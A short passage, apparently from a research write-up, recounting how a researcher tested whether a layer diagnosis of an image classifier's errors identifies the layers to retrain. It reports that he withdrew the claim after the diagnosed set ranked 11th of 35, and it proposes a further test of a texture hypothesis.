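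Pasichnyk first took this as evidence that the diagnosis identifies the layers to repair. He later retrained each of the 35 possible sets of three layers, starting from a second network with 453 errors. The diagnosed set came 11th, with a net gain of 7, while the others ranged from a gain of 18 to a loss of 20. A randomly chosen set would do at least as well 31% of the time, so he withdrew the claim. Sets that included the top-ranked layer did better on average than those without it, so the ranking may still contain some information.

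The failed repair removes the apparent support for assigning confusions to those layers. The diagnosis could still be right, since the layer where a confusion starts may not be the best one to retrain. The claim about brown texture needs a separate test, such as changing the deer's colour and comparing the effect with that of an equally large change to the background.
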